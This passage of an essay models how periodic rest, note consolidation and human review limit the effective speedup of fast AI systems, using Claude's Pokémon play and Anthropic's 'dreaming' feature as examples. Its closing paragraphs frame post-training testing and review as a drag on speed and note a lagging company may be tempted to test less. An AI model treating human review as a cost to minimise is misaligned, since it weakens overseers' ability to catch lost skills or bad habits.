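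A larger memory doesn't make up for an inaccurate one. After about 10,000 steps of the game, the older Claude Sonnet 3.7 had written 413 files of notes and won one badge, while Claude Fable 5 had written ten files and won four. Sonnet once spent 17 steps in a row creating and deleting files without making a move. Thomas points out in *Claude tournait en rond dans Pokémon* that Anthropic was describing individual games, not a statistical comparison, and that Fable 5 is a much better model in other ways too. The rescue on the mountain shows that dreaming can correct a false memory, but not how often it would.

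Thomas also notes that this kind of dreaming edits files and doesn't retrain the model. A model with fixed weights doesn't itself need sleep, because nothing it does can saturate its connections or overwrite an old skill. The text it is working on may grow too long and its notes may go out of date, but a separate process can deal with both.

That process can run while the agent works. Mint's *Claude can now 'dream' as Anthropic races to build ‘self improving’ AI* reports that a dream can take tens of minutes and cover up to 100 past sessions. The Decoder's *Claude's new "Dreaming" feature is designed to let AI agents learn* explains that a dream builds a new set of notes and leaves the original intact. An agent could therefore keep using the old notes until the new ones were ready. At k = 1,000, a 30-minute dream would mean about three subjective weeks with the old notes. Whatever the agent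 had written during that time would then have to be merged into the new notes, which is inconvenient but much less disruptive than stopping.

### Rest that takes a fixed time

Anthropic lets developers review the new notes from dreaming before an agent uses them. Faster chips don't shorten that review, because people do the reading.

Suppose an AI has to stop for ten minutes of clock time after every 16 subjective hours, whether for a review or because its consolidation can't go any faster. At k = 1,000, the 16 hours take 58 seconds and the stop takes ten minutes. The AI therefore does 960 minutes of thinking in about 10.96 minutes, which is an effective speedup of only 88. If A is the subjective time between stops and F is the clock time each stop takes, then

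effective speedup = A / (A/k + F)

However large k becomes, this can't exceed A/F, which here is 960/10, or 96. This limit is an instance of Amdahl's law, with rest as the part that doesn't speed up.

| Speedup factor (k) | Effective speedup if sleep speeds up too (8 hours in 24) | Effective speedup if each rest takes 10 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6.7 | 9.1 |
| 100 | 67 | 49 |
| 1,000 | 667 | 88 |
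| 1,000,000 | about 667,000 | 96 |

Below k = 48, the fixed ten-minute rest takes less time than eight subjective hours of sleep. At k = 1,000, the fixed rest cuts the AI's average speed by more than nine-tenths, and a rival at the same k that never rested would do about 11 times as much thinking.

An AI loses less by resting if it has to wait anyway. If its experiment takes an hour, it can rest while the experiment runs and lose nothing. Fixed rests would therefore hold it back most in self-contained work such as mathematics, where a fast mind otherwise has its greatest advantage.

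Rest matters in a contest only if the AI can't speed it up, skip it or hand it to a copy. An emulated person's sleep can be sped up along with their thinking, a spur (a copy made for one short task) can finish before it needs to sleep, and a language model with fixed weights can let another process organize its notes. An AI that keeps changing its own weights has fewer options. If it skips consolidation, it risks forgetting old skills. If a copy consolidates while the original keeps working, the original will learn things that the copy misses, and merging their weights is much harder than merging two files of notes.

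Its owners would also have good reason to test it after each round of learning, in case it had lost a skill or picked up a bad habit. If they tested it for one calendar day after every subjective year, its effective speedup could never exceed a factor of 365. They could raise that limit by testing less often or less thoroughly, and a company behind its competitors might well be tempted to do so.
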